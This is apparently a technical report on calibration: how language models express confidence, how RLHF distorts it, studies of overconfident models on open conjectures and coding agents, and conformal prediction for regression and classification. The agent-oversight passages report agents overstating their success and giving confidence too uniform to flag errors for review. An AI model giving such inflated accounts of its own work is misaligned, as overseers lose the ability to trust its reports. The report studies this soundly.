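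Asking the model whether its answer is true solves the *Middlemarch* problem, since "George Eliot" and "Mary Ann Evans" should both get a high probability of being true. This method needs one extra query and still requires token probabilities. Its main weakness is that the same model both answers and checks. If the model learned in training that Jane Austen wrote *Middlemarch*, it will probably rate that answer as true as well.

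*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test of 11 models from 2024 and 2025. The models were given ready-made answers, nearly half of them deliberately false, and asked how likely each one was to be correct. They tended to be overconfident. The test used the numbers the models wrote down rather than token probabilities, but the task of judging a supplied answer was the same.

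### Agreement among repeated samples

Language models usually pick each token at random according to its probability, so the same question can produce different answers. An analyst can ask the question ten times and use the share of samples that give the most common answer as the model's confidence. If the model answers "George Eliot" five times, "Mary Ann Evans" three times and "Jane Austen" twice, its confidence is 0.5, or 0.8 if the analyst recognizes that the first two names belong to the same person.

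Measuring agreement between sampled answers uses only their text, but ten samples take about ten times as much computation as one. The method also needs a way to tell whether two answers mean the same thing. This is easy for dates and multiple-choice letters but hard for reports or computer programs, where two correct versions may share almost no lines.

Asking a model the same question repeatedly can't expose a mistake that it makes every time. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), Cacioli asked Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, 2,000 trivia questions ten times each. All ten answers were right for 963 questions and all ten were wrong for 729. The other 308 questions got a mix of right and wrong answers. The most common answer was wrong for 893 questions.

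Cacioli reports an AUROC of 0.999 for this signal, which would make it almost perfect at separating right answers from wrong ones. But the figure appears to come from counting how many of the ten samples were *correct*, which requires the answer key. Agreement among the samples alone would do worse wherever the model repeats the same wrong answer.

### Verbalized confidence

The easiest way to get a model's confidence is to ask for it, which works with any model and takes a single query. ffrench-Constant and colleagues, for example, told models to give a whole number from 0 to 100 with each answer, and explained that 100 means complete certainty and 25 means a random guess among four options. But the model produces this number in the same way as the rest of its text, and the number is not guaranteed to match the probabilities inside the network. It may partly reflect the wording of the prompt.

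When Cacioli asked Gemma for a percentage, it gave a number at or near the maximum 97.7% of the time, although it answered only 57.2% of the questions correctly. The stated number distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.554. First-token entropy reached 0.701 on the same questions. A simple classifier trained on the network's internal activity reached 0.837, so the network contained a good deal of information about its errors that the stated number didn't reflect.

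Cacioli then tried to train the model to state better confidence numbers, using its success rate over ten samples as the target. His first attempt used only questions where the most common answer was right, so nearly all the targets were high. The model learned to give a high number every time, and the AUROC fell to 0.509. His second attempt used all 2,000 questions and raised the AUROC to 0.774. The model now gave almost every answer a confidence of either 5% or 95%. The answers it gave 5% were right 22.3% of the time, and those it gave 95% were right 77.1% of the time. Its accuracy also fell, to 49.7%. The second attempt needs repeating because he made it after the first failed, outside his preregistered plan.

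### How training on human preferences disturbs calibration

Language models first learn to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. This training minimises log loss, which favours accurate probabilities. Most chat models then go through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a separate model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and further training pushes the language model towards answers with a high predicted rating.

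The second stage has a different optimum. Suppose that, as far as the model can tell, answer A is right with probability 0.7 and answer B with probability 0.3, and that a right answer earns a reward of 1. If the model writes A with probability $q$, its expected reward is

$$R(q) = 0.7q + 0.3(1-q) = 0.3 + 0.4q.$$

Log loss would be lowest at $q = 0.7$, but the reward keeps rising until $q = 1$. A model that always writes A will answer correctly more often, but its token probabilities will no longer show that A is wrong 30% of the time.

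In practice, developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. If the original probabilities were 0.7 and 0.3 and the penalty has weight $\beta$, the best $q$ satisfies

$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{0.7}{0.3}\,e^{0.4/\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 0.2$ this gives $q = 0.945$. The model is still overconfident, though less so than without the penalty. Stated confidence can also become less accurate if the people who compare answers prefer the ones that sound sure, because training will then reward sounding sure.

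Work by Kadavath and colleagues had encouraged the view that models carry usable information about what they know, which helps explain why researchers began asking models to state their confidence. In 2023, Katherine Tian and colleagues reported in *Just Ask for Calibration* that, after RLHF, a model's stated confidence could be better calibrated than its token probabilities. Cacioli, summarizing that work, notes that the stated numbers were still too high when researchers simply asked for them.

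### How good the stated numbers are now

ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested stated confidence in 15 models with ConfidenceBench, a private set of 200 multiple-choice questions. A quarter of them need careful arithmetic, a quarter need the reader to picture a physical scene, and a quarter ask for exact words from well-known books. The remaining 50 are practically unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. Each model answered the whole set three times. One human volunteer also answered it, with internet access and one minute per question.

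The table shows the two best models, the volunteer, a model from the lower half and the worst model. The last column, calculated for this report as a comparison, shows the Brier score each would have had by stating its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer.

| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score with constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
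| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Someone who guessed at random and always stated 25% would get a Brier score of 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse than that. This is less damning than it sounds, because such a guesser gets a good score by being usually wrong and stating a low confidence. Claude Opus 4.1 is one of the five, yet its stated numbers still did better than a constant would have. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's stated numbers did much worse than a constant. Nearly all of its numbers were either close to 25% or above 80%, and they had little relation to whether the answer was right.

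The two best models had slightly lower Brier scores than the volunteer, but the volunteer had the lowest ECE and improved the most over stating a constant confidence. One person is too few to show how people in general compare. The task is also easier by design than it would be in most workplaces, because anyone who recognizes that a question about a kiosk in Madrid is unknowable can state 25% and be about as confident as they should be.

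Calibration depends heavily on how hard the questions are. In a preregistered analysis of 11 models, Michael and colleagues found that stated confidence averaged 88%, while 79% of answers were right. The models were overconfident on logic puzzles from the American law school admission test, where accuracy averaged 58.6%, and mostly underconfident on easier questions about science and reading passages. People show the same pattern, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. A likely explanation is that confidence follows difficulty only loosely, so it changes less than accuracy does between easy and hard questions.

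To vary difficulty without changing the subject, Michael and colleagues had models guess the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and current age, and state the chance that the guess was correct to within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. The true probabilities came from official life tables. For the one-year margin, the models stated 34.2% on average when the true figure was 9.6%. Over all margins, the five models marketed as reasoning models had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the six chat models, although both groups guessed about equally well.

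### One hundred open conjectures

Mathematicians have begun to use language models on unsolved problems, whose difficulty nobody can judge in advance. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, an OpenAI model, to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a field that uses differential equations to study curved shapes such as soap films. They asked for half to be little known and half somewhat known, and told the model to choose only conjectures it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling. The model had to state its estimate for each conjecture before trying to settle it.

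The model worked on all 100 from 12 August to 1 September 2026. It could search the literature, run calculations and use parallel copies of itself as researchers and reviewers. The team accepted a solution only after a separate copy had checked it. They also produced a version of each proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step, though some of these versions assume geometric facts that Lean's library doesn't yet cover.

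Thirteen conjectures were excluded. Eight had been solved before the model stated its chances, two by the model itself while it was making the list and six in published work. Three were not clear true-or-false statements. For the last two, the model found answers that worked because the team's wording had left out a condition, so they did not settle what the original mathematicians had meant to ask.

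Across the 87 valid open problems, the model's mean stated chance of success was 0.617, which implies about 54 solutions. It solved nine, a success rate of 0.103.

| Stated chance | Problems | Average stated chance | Solved | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 | 37.5% |
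| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 | 0% |

The numbers were very poor as probabilities. The ECE was 0.513 and the Brier score was 0.351; stating 50% for every problem would have given a better Brier score of 0.25. The model often treated a promising partial result as nearly a proof. For example, it gave itself an 85% chance on a conjecture about a surface called the critical hyperbolic catenoid. It reduced the question to the signs of two quantities but could not determine them.

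The same numbers worked much better as a ranking, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model solved four of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or above (23.5%) and five of the other 70 (7.1%). A mathematician with time for only 17 problems would have done well to choose those, though she shouldn't have expected to solve most of them. The scores resemble those of the overconfident Model C, whose ranking was still useful. Recalibration could lower the numbers, but nine successes are very few to fit a correction to.

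The model was clearly overconfident on this set of problems, since the 95% interval for its success rate is only 5.5% to 18.5%. However, it chose the problems itself, keeping those it gave more than a 50% chance of success. If its estimates are noisy, this rule favours problems whose chances it overestimated, so the gap between its confidence and its success rate might be smaller on a list drawn up by someone else. The study also covers only one model in one field.

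The evidence for the ranking is weaker. Five of the nine solved problems came from two families in which one argument settled several conjectures, so the nine successes are not independent. When Khaitan and colleagues resampled related problems in groups to account for this, the 95% interval for the AUROC ran from 0.407 to 0.906, which includes chance. Only one success came from the better-known half of the list. Khaitan and colleagues also don't report how much effort the model spent on each problem. If it spent more on those it had rated highly, the ratings would look more accurate than they were.

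### Low confidence as a trigger for review

An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools to carry out tasks in several steps. Many plans for overseeing agents assume that an agent can report low confidence when it needs a person to check its work. *Does Confidence-Gating Work?* tested this assumption on 2,004 decisions by two models, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The decisions came from school mathematics problems, exam questions in many subjects, questions that invite common misconceptions, and SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix.

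In a small study of two models that are now old, confidence was a useful signal in structured question answering but gave little useful signal in software engineering. The study's author considers this difference between domains more reliable than the exact figures. An exploratory comparison of confidence with agreement among samples used only 110 decisions.

Newer models have similar trouble with software. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) tested GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on 100 tasks from the harder SWE-bench Pro. When agents running on GPT-5.2-Codex reviewed finished code, they predicted a 73% success rate on average, but the true rate was 35%. The gaps were similar for the other two models. Agents that assessed work still in progress became less confident as they saw more of it, but their confidence fell equally for tasks that later succeeded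 and tasks that failed, so the drop couldn't be used to choose which work to check. Asking agents to find bugs, rather than to verify that the code was correct, reduced overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points.

Stable confidence is easier to achieve than informative confidence. A model that stated the same uncertainty for every case would be perfectly stable, but its stated uncertainty wouldn't help identify its errors. *Stable Decision Routing in Agentic Financial AI via Self-Reported Uncertainty Signals* used stated uncertainty to decide which of 300 synthetic credit applications should go to a person. After changes to the applications, the routing flipped 69% less often than with simple hand-written rules. The experiment had no correct decisions to compare against, so it can't show whether the applications sent for review were the ones the model got wrong.

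Question answering also becomes harder to oversee when the model has to find the evidence itself. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave models from six companies 41 questions to answer from a folder of invented financial and insurance documents. Each model answered every question three times. In one condition the folder held only the documents needed for the answer, and in the other it also held many irrelevant ones.

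Given only the relevant documents, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated a confidence of 90 or more for all 123 of its answers, and 82.9% were right. A rule that sent every answer below 90 to a person would have caught none of the 21 errors. With the full folder, the rule would have caught four of 26 errors. Anthropic's Fable 5 was better calibrated. With the full folder, it was right on 88.9% of the answers where it stated a confidence of 90 or more, and on 65.4% of those where it stated 80 to 89.

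These results call for some caution. Sánchez, the sole author, works for Toryx, a company that plans to test the remedy he recommends, a system for linking answers to their sources. The questions were made for the project, and Claude models, including Fable 5, helped with analysis and drafting. The automatic grader also marked some correct answers wrong because of details such as the format of a date. By its scoring, 72% of the wrong answers in the full-folder condition had a stated confidence of 80 or more, but a provisional rescoring lowered that share to about 50%.

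## How a regression model states its uncertainty

Many high-stakes predictions are numbers, such as a patient's blood pressure, the price of a house, or the stress at which a steel part will fail. A regression model makes this kind of prediction. Its basic output is a single value, such as a systolic blood pressure of 132 mmHg, which doesn't indicate how far off it might be.

Suppose a doctor treats patients whose blood pressure is above 140 mmHg, and a model predicts 132 for one patient. If the model's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 mmHg, the patient has about a 2% chance of being above 140. If the standard deviation is 10 mmHg, the chance is about 21%, and the doctor may well want another measurement.

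A classifier can attach a probability to its label, but a regression model that predicts a pressure of 132 can't usefully attach one to that value, because the true pressure will almost never be exactly 132. It has to give a prediction interval instead, which is a range meant to contain the true value with a stated probability, such as "116 to 148 with 90% probability". To produce one, the model must output a spread, a pair of quantiles, or a probability distribution as well as its best guess.

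### Predicting a mean and a variance

A common approach is to give the network two outputs for each case $x$, a mean $\mu(x)$ and a variance $\sigma^2(x)$, and to treat the outcome as a draw from a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve) with that mean and variance. Training then minimizes the Gaussian log loss. For an outcome $y$, leaving out a constant, it is

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln \sigma^2(x) + \frac{(y-\mu(x))^2}{2\sigma^2(x)}.$$

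The first term penalizes a large variance and the second penalizes errors that are large compared with the variance. If the prediction is off by 10, the loss is 3.61 at $\sigma = 5$, 2.80 at $\sigma = 10$ and 3.12 at $\sigma = 20$. Over many similar cases, the loss is lowest when $\sigma^2$ equals the average squared error, so in principle the network learns to predict how large its errors are.

The variance can be wrong for several reasons. For example, a large network that fits its training cases too closely becomes overconfident, as classifiers do, and gives intervals that are too narrow.

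The loss can also make a network give up on difficult cases, as Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022), in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, showed. Training adjusts the mean in proportion to

$$\frac{\mu(x)-y}{\sigma^2(x)}.$$

Dividing the error by the variance gives 1 for an easy case with an error of 1 and $\sigma = 1$, but 0.1 for a hard case with an error of 10 and $\sigma = 10$. The easy case therefore has ten times as much influence on the mean, although its error is a tenth the size. As training continues, the network fits the easy cases better, their variance shrinks, and their influence grows. On the hard cases, the network ends up with poor predictions and a large variance.

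Seitzer and colleagues showed this on a simple wave with almost no noise. A network trained with the Gaussian log loss still fitted part of the wave badly after 10 million updates, while one trained on squared error alone found a good fit after about 100,000. In a second dataset, on the motion of a sliding object, the neglected cases were the most important because they captured the physical interactions. A large predicted variance can therefore mean that the network never learned the pattern, even if the outcome is barely noisy.

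Their remedy multiplies each case's loss by $\sigma^{2\beta}$, which is treated as a fixed weight during training. Setting $\beta = 0$ gives the original loss, and setting $\beta = 1$ trains the mean as squared error would. They found that $\beta = 0.5$ generally gave the best compromise. In the example above, this value gives the easy and the hard case equal influence.

The Gaussian shape may also be wrong. Hospital stays, for example, are never negative and are occasionally very long. If stays follow an exponential distribution with a mean and standard deviation of 5 days, the Gaussian 90% interval runs from −3.2 to 13.2 days. About 7% of patients stay longer than 13.2 days, rather than the intended 5%, and none fall below the lower end. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) points out that when the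 shape is wrong, even unlimited data may not make $\sigma$ reliable.

### Adding the disagreement between models

The predicted variance covers only noise in the outcome. As with classifiers, an ensemble adds the disagreement between its copies. If copy $m$ predicts a mean $\mu_m$ and variance $\sigma_m^2$, the total variance is

$$\sigma^2_{\text{total}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \sigma_m^2 + \frac{1}{M}\sum_m (\mu_m - \bar{\mu})^2.$$

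Suppose five copies of a model predict 128, 130, 131, 133 and 138 mmHg, each with a noise standard deviation of 10. The average prediction is 132. The noise contributes 100 to the variance and the disagreement between copies contributes 11.6, so the total standard deviation is 10.6 and the 90% interval is 132 ± 17. An interval based only on the disagreement would be 132 ± 6 and would contain only about 40% of the true values.

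*Distribution-Free Conformal Prediction for Steel Fatigue Strength* (2026) compared seven ways of making 90% intervals for the stress that steel can withstand under repeated loading. The intervals from an ensemble of models trained on random resamples of the data covered only 65.0% of the true values, because they reflected the disagreement between the models but not the scatter in the strength of the steel. These intervals were 46.1 megapascals wide on average, compared with 106.5 for a method that covered 93.0%.

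### Predicting quantiles

Quantile regression predicts quantiles of an outcome without assuming a bell curve. The 95% quantile is the value the outcome falls below 95% of the time. A model that predicts the 5% and 95% quantiles for each case gives a 90% interval, which can extend further on one side of the best guess than on the other.

To learn the quantile at level $\gamma$, the model minimizes the pinball loss. For a predicted quantile $t$ and an outcome $y$, it is

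$$L_\gamma(t, y) = \begin{cases} \gamma\,(y-t) & \text{if } y > t,\\ (1-\gamma)\,(t-y) & \text{if } y \le t. \end{cases}$$

At $\gamma = 0.95$, predicting 10 too low costs 9.5 and predicting 10 too high costs 0.5. The model does best by aiming high, but only up to a point. Raising $t$ by a small amount saves 0.95 per unit whenever the outcome is above $t$ and costs 0.05 per unit whenever it is below. The savings and costs balance when

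$$0.95 \cdot P(y > t) = 0.05 \cdot P(y \le t),$$

which happens exactly when 95% of outcomes are below $t$.

Angelopoulos and Bates prefer quantile regression to a predicted standard deviation where possible, because it estimates the ends of the interval directly. But the fitted quantiles can still be wrong, particularly in the tails of the distribution, where there are few training cases. Quantile regression can also give wide intervals. In the steel study, its intervals, after a correction to secure their coverage, were about twice as wide as those of the other methods that reached the target coverage.

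### Calibration for predicted numbers

To check 90% intervals, an analyst counts how many true values fall inside them. This share is the coverage of the intervals, and it should be about 90%. If the model outputs a whole distribution, the analyst can check every level at once. Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon (2018), in *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression*, define a model as calibrated if

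$$P\bigl(Y \le F_X^{-1}(p)\bigr) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1},$$

where $F_X^{-1}(p)$ is the model's $p$ quantile for input $X$. For example, 10% of outcomes should fall below the predicted 10% quantiles and 95% below the predicted 95% quantiles. Coverage then follows for any interval between two quantiles.

The same condition can also be checked with a histogram. For each case, the analyst computes the probability integral transform, $F_x(y)$, which is the probability that the model gave to values at or below the true one. If the model predicted a mean of 132 with a standard deviation of 10 and the true value was 148.4, the transform is 0.95. For a calibrated model with continuous outcomes, the transforms are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so the histogram is flat. Too many values near 0 and 1 indicate that the predicted distributions are too narrow, and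 too many in the middle indicate that they are too wide. The Gaussian intervals for hospital stays have a coverage of 93%, which looks close enough to 90%, but the histogram would have no values near 0.

A forecast can have a flat histogram without being useful. If a model gave every patient the blood-pressure distribution of the whole population, its histogram would be flat, but like Model B it would never show which patients' predictions were more uncertain. Forecasters therefore also want sharpness, meaning distributions as narrow as calibration permits.

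### Recalibrating a regression model

Kuleshov and colleagues correct a miscalibrated model much as isotonic regression corrects a classifier. They compute the transform $F_x(y)$ for each held-out case, then calculate the share of cases with $F_x(y) \le p$ for each level $p$. They use isotonic regression to fit a rising curve $R(p)$ to these shares, and the corrected distribution for a new case is $R(F_x(y))$.

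Suppose only 80 of 100 held-out outcomes fall below the model's 95% quantile. The correction relabels that quantile as the 80% quantile. The corrected 95% quantile is then the original quantile that 95 of the 100 outcomes fell below, perhaps the model's 99.9% quantile.

They tested the method on eight public datasets of 194 to 8,192 cases, measuring calibration error as the sum of the squared gaps between stated and observed frequencies. The method reduced this error for a Bayesian neural network on all eight datasets, in one case from 0.205 to 0.017. For a simpler Bayesian linear model, it reduced the error on six datasets and slightly increased it on two. The corrected network was also better calibrated than an ensemble on every dataset, but this comparison favours the network because the ensemble was not corrected.

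The curve $R$ is the same for every case, so it can't correct intervals that are too narrow for one group and too wide for another. Recalibrating a classifier has a similar limitation.

### Split conformal prediction

The methods so far offer no guarantee for a limited amount of data. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and others developed in the early 2000s, does. It uses errors on held-out data to build intervals with a guaranteed average coverage, whatever the model. Its most widely used version is split conformal prediction. For a target coverage of $1-\alpha$, it works as follows:

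1. Train a model $f$ on one part of the data.
2. Run it on the other part, which has $n$ cases, and record each absolute error $|y_i - f(x_i)|$.
3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest and take the one in position $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up. Call it $\hat{q}$.
4. For a new case $x$, report the interval from $f(x) - \hat{q}$ to $f(x) + \hat{q}$.

With 99 held-out errors and a target of 90%, $k$ is $100 \times 0.9 = 90$, so $\hat{q}$ is the 90th smallest error. If that error is 14 mmHg, the interval for a patient with a predicted value of 132 mmHg is 118 to 146 mmHg.

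The method works because the new patient's error is of the same kind as the 99 old ones. If all 100 errors are ranked by size and there are no ties, the new one is equally likely to be in any position. It therefore has a probability of exactly 90% of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the true value is inside the interval. For other values of $n$ the coverage is at least $1-\alpha$ and, without ties, at most $1-\alpha+1/(n+1)$.

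The argument needs no assumption about the model or the shape of the errors. A poor model still gets 90% coverage, but with very wide intervals. The held-out cases and the new case must be exchangeable, meaning that they would be equally likely to occur in any order. Independent draws from the same population are exchangeable. If the hospital changes its measuring device or starts to admit sicker patients, the new errors may be larger than the old ones and the guarantee no longer holds. Ninety-nine readings from three patients would not guarantee 90% coverage for a fourth patient, because readings from the same person resemble each other.

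The guarantee is also an average over possible sets of held-out cases, but a hospital has only one set. With 99 errors, the hospital's actual coverage varies around 90% with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, so 86% or 94% would not be unusual. With 1,000 errors, coverage is typically between 88% and 92%, which is why Angelopoulos and Bates suggest about 1,000 held-out cases for most purposes.

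### Intervals of different widths and sets of labels

The basic method gives every patient an interval of the same width, so it can't show which predictions are less certain. To fix this, the analyst divides each error in step 2 by the model's predicted standard deviation $\sigma(x)$, and the interval in step 4 becomes $f(x) \pm \hat{q}\,\sigma(x)$. If $\hat{q}$ is 2.1, a patient with a predicted standard deviation of 5 gets an interval of ±10.5, and a patient with 12 gets ±25.2.

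The analyst can adjust predicted quantiles in a similar way. They record how far each true value lies outside its predicted interval, counting the distance as negative if the value lies inside, and take $\hat{q}$ from the sorted list. Moving both ends of every interval outwards by $\hat{q}$ then gives the desired coverage. If the original intervals were too wide, $\hat{q}$ is negative and the intervals shrink.

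Classifiers can use the same procedure, with a set of labels in place of an interval. For each held-out case, the analyst computes 1 minus the softmax probability of the true label, then sorts these scores and finds $\hat{q}$ as before. The set for a new case contains every label with a probability of at least $1-\hat{q}$. If $\hat{q}$ is 0.70 for the classifier that sorts head scans into "no bleed", "bleed" and "unreadable", a label needs a probability of at least 0.30. A scan with probabilities of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017 gets the set {no bleed}. A scan with 0.55, 0.40 and 0.05 gets {no bleed, bleed}, which could be a reason to have a radiologist look at the scan soon. It is still unclear how much such sets help people decide, as *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) argues.

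These simple sets are the smallest on average, but they tend to cover hard cases too rarely and easy ones too often. Adaptive prediction sets reduce this problem by adding labels, from most to least probable, until their total probability passes a threshold, which again comes from held-out cases.

### Ninety percent on average

Conformal prediction guarantees only that, across all patients, 90% of intervals contain the true value. A doctor who reads "118 to 146 with 90% probability" will probably take it as a statement about the patient in front of her.

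Suppose 95% of patients have common conditions and their intervals are right 94% of the time. For the other 5%, who have a rare condition, the intervals are right 14% of the time. The overall coverage is

$$0.95 \times 0.94 + 0.05 \times 0.14 = 0.90,$$

as promised. Among 10,000 patients, 9,500 have common conditions and 570 of their intervals miss. The 500 patients with the rare condition account for another 430 misses. Someone who checks overall coverage every month would find nothing wrong.

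Large groups can't fall far short in this way. A group that makes up 80% of patients must have coverage of at least 87.5%, even if every interval for the other patients is right. A group that makes up 10% or less could have zero coverage.

Coverage can also differ between wide and narrow intervals. This matters if a hospital wants software to handle the cases with narrow intervals, because the 90% coverage may not hold for those cases. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend calculating coverage separately by the size of the interval or set, and by known features such as age, and then checking the lowest figure.

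### Why no method can guarantee coverage for every input

The doctor would like a stronger guarantee, that for every possible input $x$,

$$P\bigl(Y \in C(X) \mid X = x\bigr) \ge 1-\alpha,$$

where $C(X)$ is the interval. Vovk in 2012, and Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman in 2014, proved that no useful method can guarantee this for every distribution of the data. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, restate the result: if a method had this guarantee, its intervals would have infinite expected length at almost every input that has no chance of recurring exactly. Most medical records are of this kind, since two patients rarely share the same age, weight and laboratory values to the last decimal.

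*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) gives a short proof. Let $x$ be any patient record and $y$ any outcome, even an absurd one such as a blood pressure of 5,000. Suppose a second world is identical to ours except that, with a tiny probability $\varepsilon$, a patient arrives with exactly the record $x$ and the outcome $y$. In that world, anyone with record $x$ is practically certain to have outcome $y$. A method with the guarantee must therefore include $y$ in its interval for $x$ at least 90% of the time.

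But the method can hardly ever distinguish the two worlds. With 1,000 training cases and an $\varepsilon$ of one in a billion, the chance that the special patient appears in the data is at most one in a million. So in our world, too, the interval for $x$ must include 5,000 with a probability of at least 90% minus one in a million. We can make $\varepsilon$ as small as we like, so the deduction disappears. The value of $y$ could have been any number, so every number must be in the interval at least 90% of the time. The interval is therefore infinitely long with a probability of at least 90%.

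The result means that a method designed to work for every possible data distribution must give useless intervals even when the data are orderly. Some method's intervals may still be about right for most patients, but no method can guarantee this without assumptions about the data.

### Weaker guarantees that are possible

A weaker goal is 90% coverage in every group that makes up at least 5% of patients. Barber and colleagues show that if these groups can be selected in any way, no method can do essentially better than the crude solution of widening all the intervals until their overall coverage is 99.5%. Then only 0.5% of intervals miss, and even if all the misses fall in a single group of 5%, that group still has 90% coverage. For Gaussian errors, this makes every interval about 1.7 times as wide, and it requires at least 199 held-out cases.

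An analyst can guarantee coverage for groups chosen in advance, such as patients under 25 and patients aged 25 to 35, by running split conformal prediction separately in each group. This method is called Mondrian conformal prediction. Each group then has its own $\hat{q}$ and at least 90% coverage on average. Every group needs at least nine held-out cases for a finite 90% interval and at least 19 for a finite 95% interval. The guarantee does not apply to smaller groups within the chosen ones.

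Barber and colleagues also give a method for overlapping groups, such as all sufficiently large sets of patients who resemble a given patient. It calculates $\hat{q}$ for every group the patient belongs to and uses the largest value. The intervals stay reasonably narrow only if the collection of groups is simple enough for the amount of data.

Finally, an analyst can assume that similar inputs have similar distributions of outcomes. Under assumptions like this, some methods approach the right coverage at each input as the amount of data grows. But they don't guarantee that coverage for any particular amount of data, and the assumption may fail for the unusual patients who most need protection.

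### Evidence from real data

Conformal methods generally achieve the average coverage that the theory promises. In the steel study, the basic split method covered 91.8% of true values over 50 random splits of the data, and a version with intervals of varying width covered 90.6%. *SPACR* (2026), which compared conformal methods on house prices, medical charges, bicycle rentals and other data, also found that all of them generally reached the desired coverage.

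Coverage can differ between parts of the data. *Conformalized Percentile Interval* (2026) split each of several datasets into four groups along the main direction in which the inputs vary. On one, a dataset about computers, all five methods fell short of 90% coverage in the same group. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) found that methods with more even coverage often had larger intervals, so a comparison that rewards only narrow intervals with the right average coverage may favour a method that covers the difficult cases poorly.

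Bench and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with models that estimate blood pressure from optical pulse recordings. No method was best throughout, because the ranking depended on the measure and on whether they assessed the whole test set or small parts of it. Checking small parts also revealed problems that did not show in the overall figures. They argue that this local reliability matters most in medicine because a doctor may have only one or a few measurements per patient.

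*When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on groups of patients. It forecasts markers of Alzheimer's disease, such as proteins in the brain and scores on memory tests, at follow-up visits 12, 24 and 48 months after the first. A band counted as right only if it contained all the markers assessed at that follow-up. The table shows the coverage of 90% bands for some of the groups among the 400 people the paper used from ADNI, a long-running study. The last column compares the width of the combined method's bands with that of a single band for everyone.

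| Group | Test visits | One band for everyone | Separate band per group | Combined method | Relative width of combined method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 277 | 90.6% | 92.4% | 91.0% | 1.0 |
| Aged 80 or over | 103 | 85.4% | 89.3% | 93.2% | 1.4 |
| Two copies of the risk gene APOE4 | 45 | 86.7% | 55.6% | 91.1% | 1.6 |
| More severe dementia (CDR-SB score above 4) | 40 | 82.5% | 77.5% | 90.0% | 2.1 |

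A single band works well for men but is too narrow for people with more severe dementia, for whom the model makes very large errors more often. More data would not help, because the band would still reflect the errors of the whole population.

Separate bands are much worse for people with two copies of APOE4, although they should solve this problem. Each round had only about 73 people for calibration, and few of them had two copies. With so few errors, the standard method gives an infinitely wide band. Zhong and colleagues considered an infinite band useless to a clinician and used the largest observed error instead, which gives up the guarantee. With $n$ errors, the coverage is $n/(n+1)$, or 80% for a group with four calibration patients.

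Their combined method gathers errors from several rounds of training to enlarge each group, calibrates each group separately, and never makes a group's band narrower than the single band for everyone. It brought all four groups to at least 90%. The individual figures are uncertain, since 82.5% of 40 visits is 33, only three visits short of the target. Across both studies they used and both forecasting models, however, the single band fell short by an average of 6.1 percentage points (95% interval 3.3 to 8.9) in groups with high genetic risk or severe disease.

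For people with more severe dementia, the combined method's bands were about twice as wide as a single band applied to everyone. Bands that wide may not help a clinician much in planning treatment, but the narrower band overstated how much the model could predict about these patients.

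## Confident errors and rare cases in classification

Classifiers can fail badly on a small group of cases even when their average performance looks fine. Wrong predictions made with very high confidence are the most dangerous for oversight, because people are least likely to check them.

Suppose a classifier makes 10,000 predictions and is perfectly calibrated on 9,900 of them. It gives the other 100 a confidence of 0.999, but only 90 of those are right. If the 100 predictions have a bin of their own, they add

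$$\frac{100}{10{,}000} \times |0.900 - 0.999| = 0.00099$$

to the expected calibration error (ECE), and the other bins add nothing. An ECE below 0.001 would normally count as excellent. But 100 predictions at 0.999 should produce 0.1 errors, and these produced 10. Someone who trusts the score expects one error in 1,000 such predictions and gets one in ten.

### What ECE leaves out

Expected calibration error (ECE) weights each bin by its size, so 1% of the predictions can add at most 0.01, even if all of them are wrong. It also counts a gap between confidence and accuracy equally at every level of confidence. If a model is overconfident by 0.05, its error rate is 50% instead of 45% at a confidence of 0.55. At 0.95, the same gap doubles the error rate from 5% to 10%, and at 0.999 it multiplies it by 51, from 0.1% to 5.1%.

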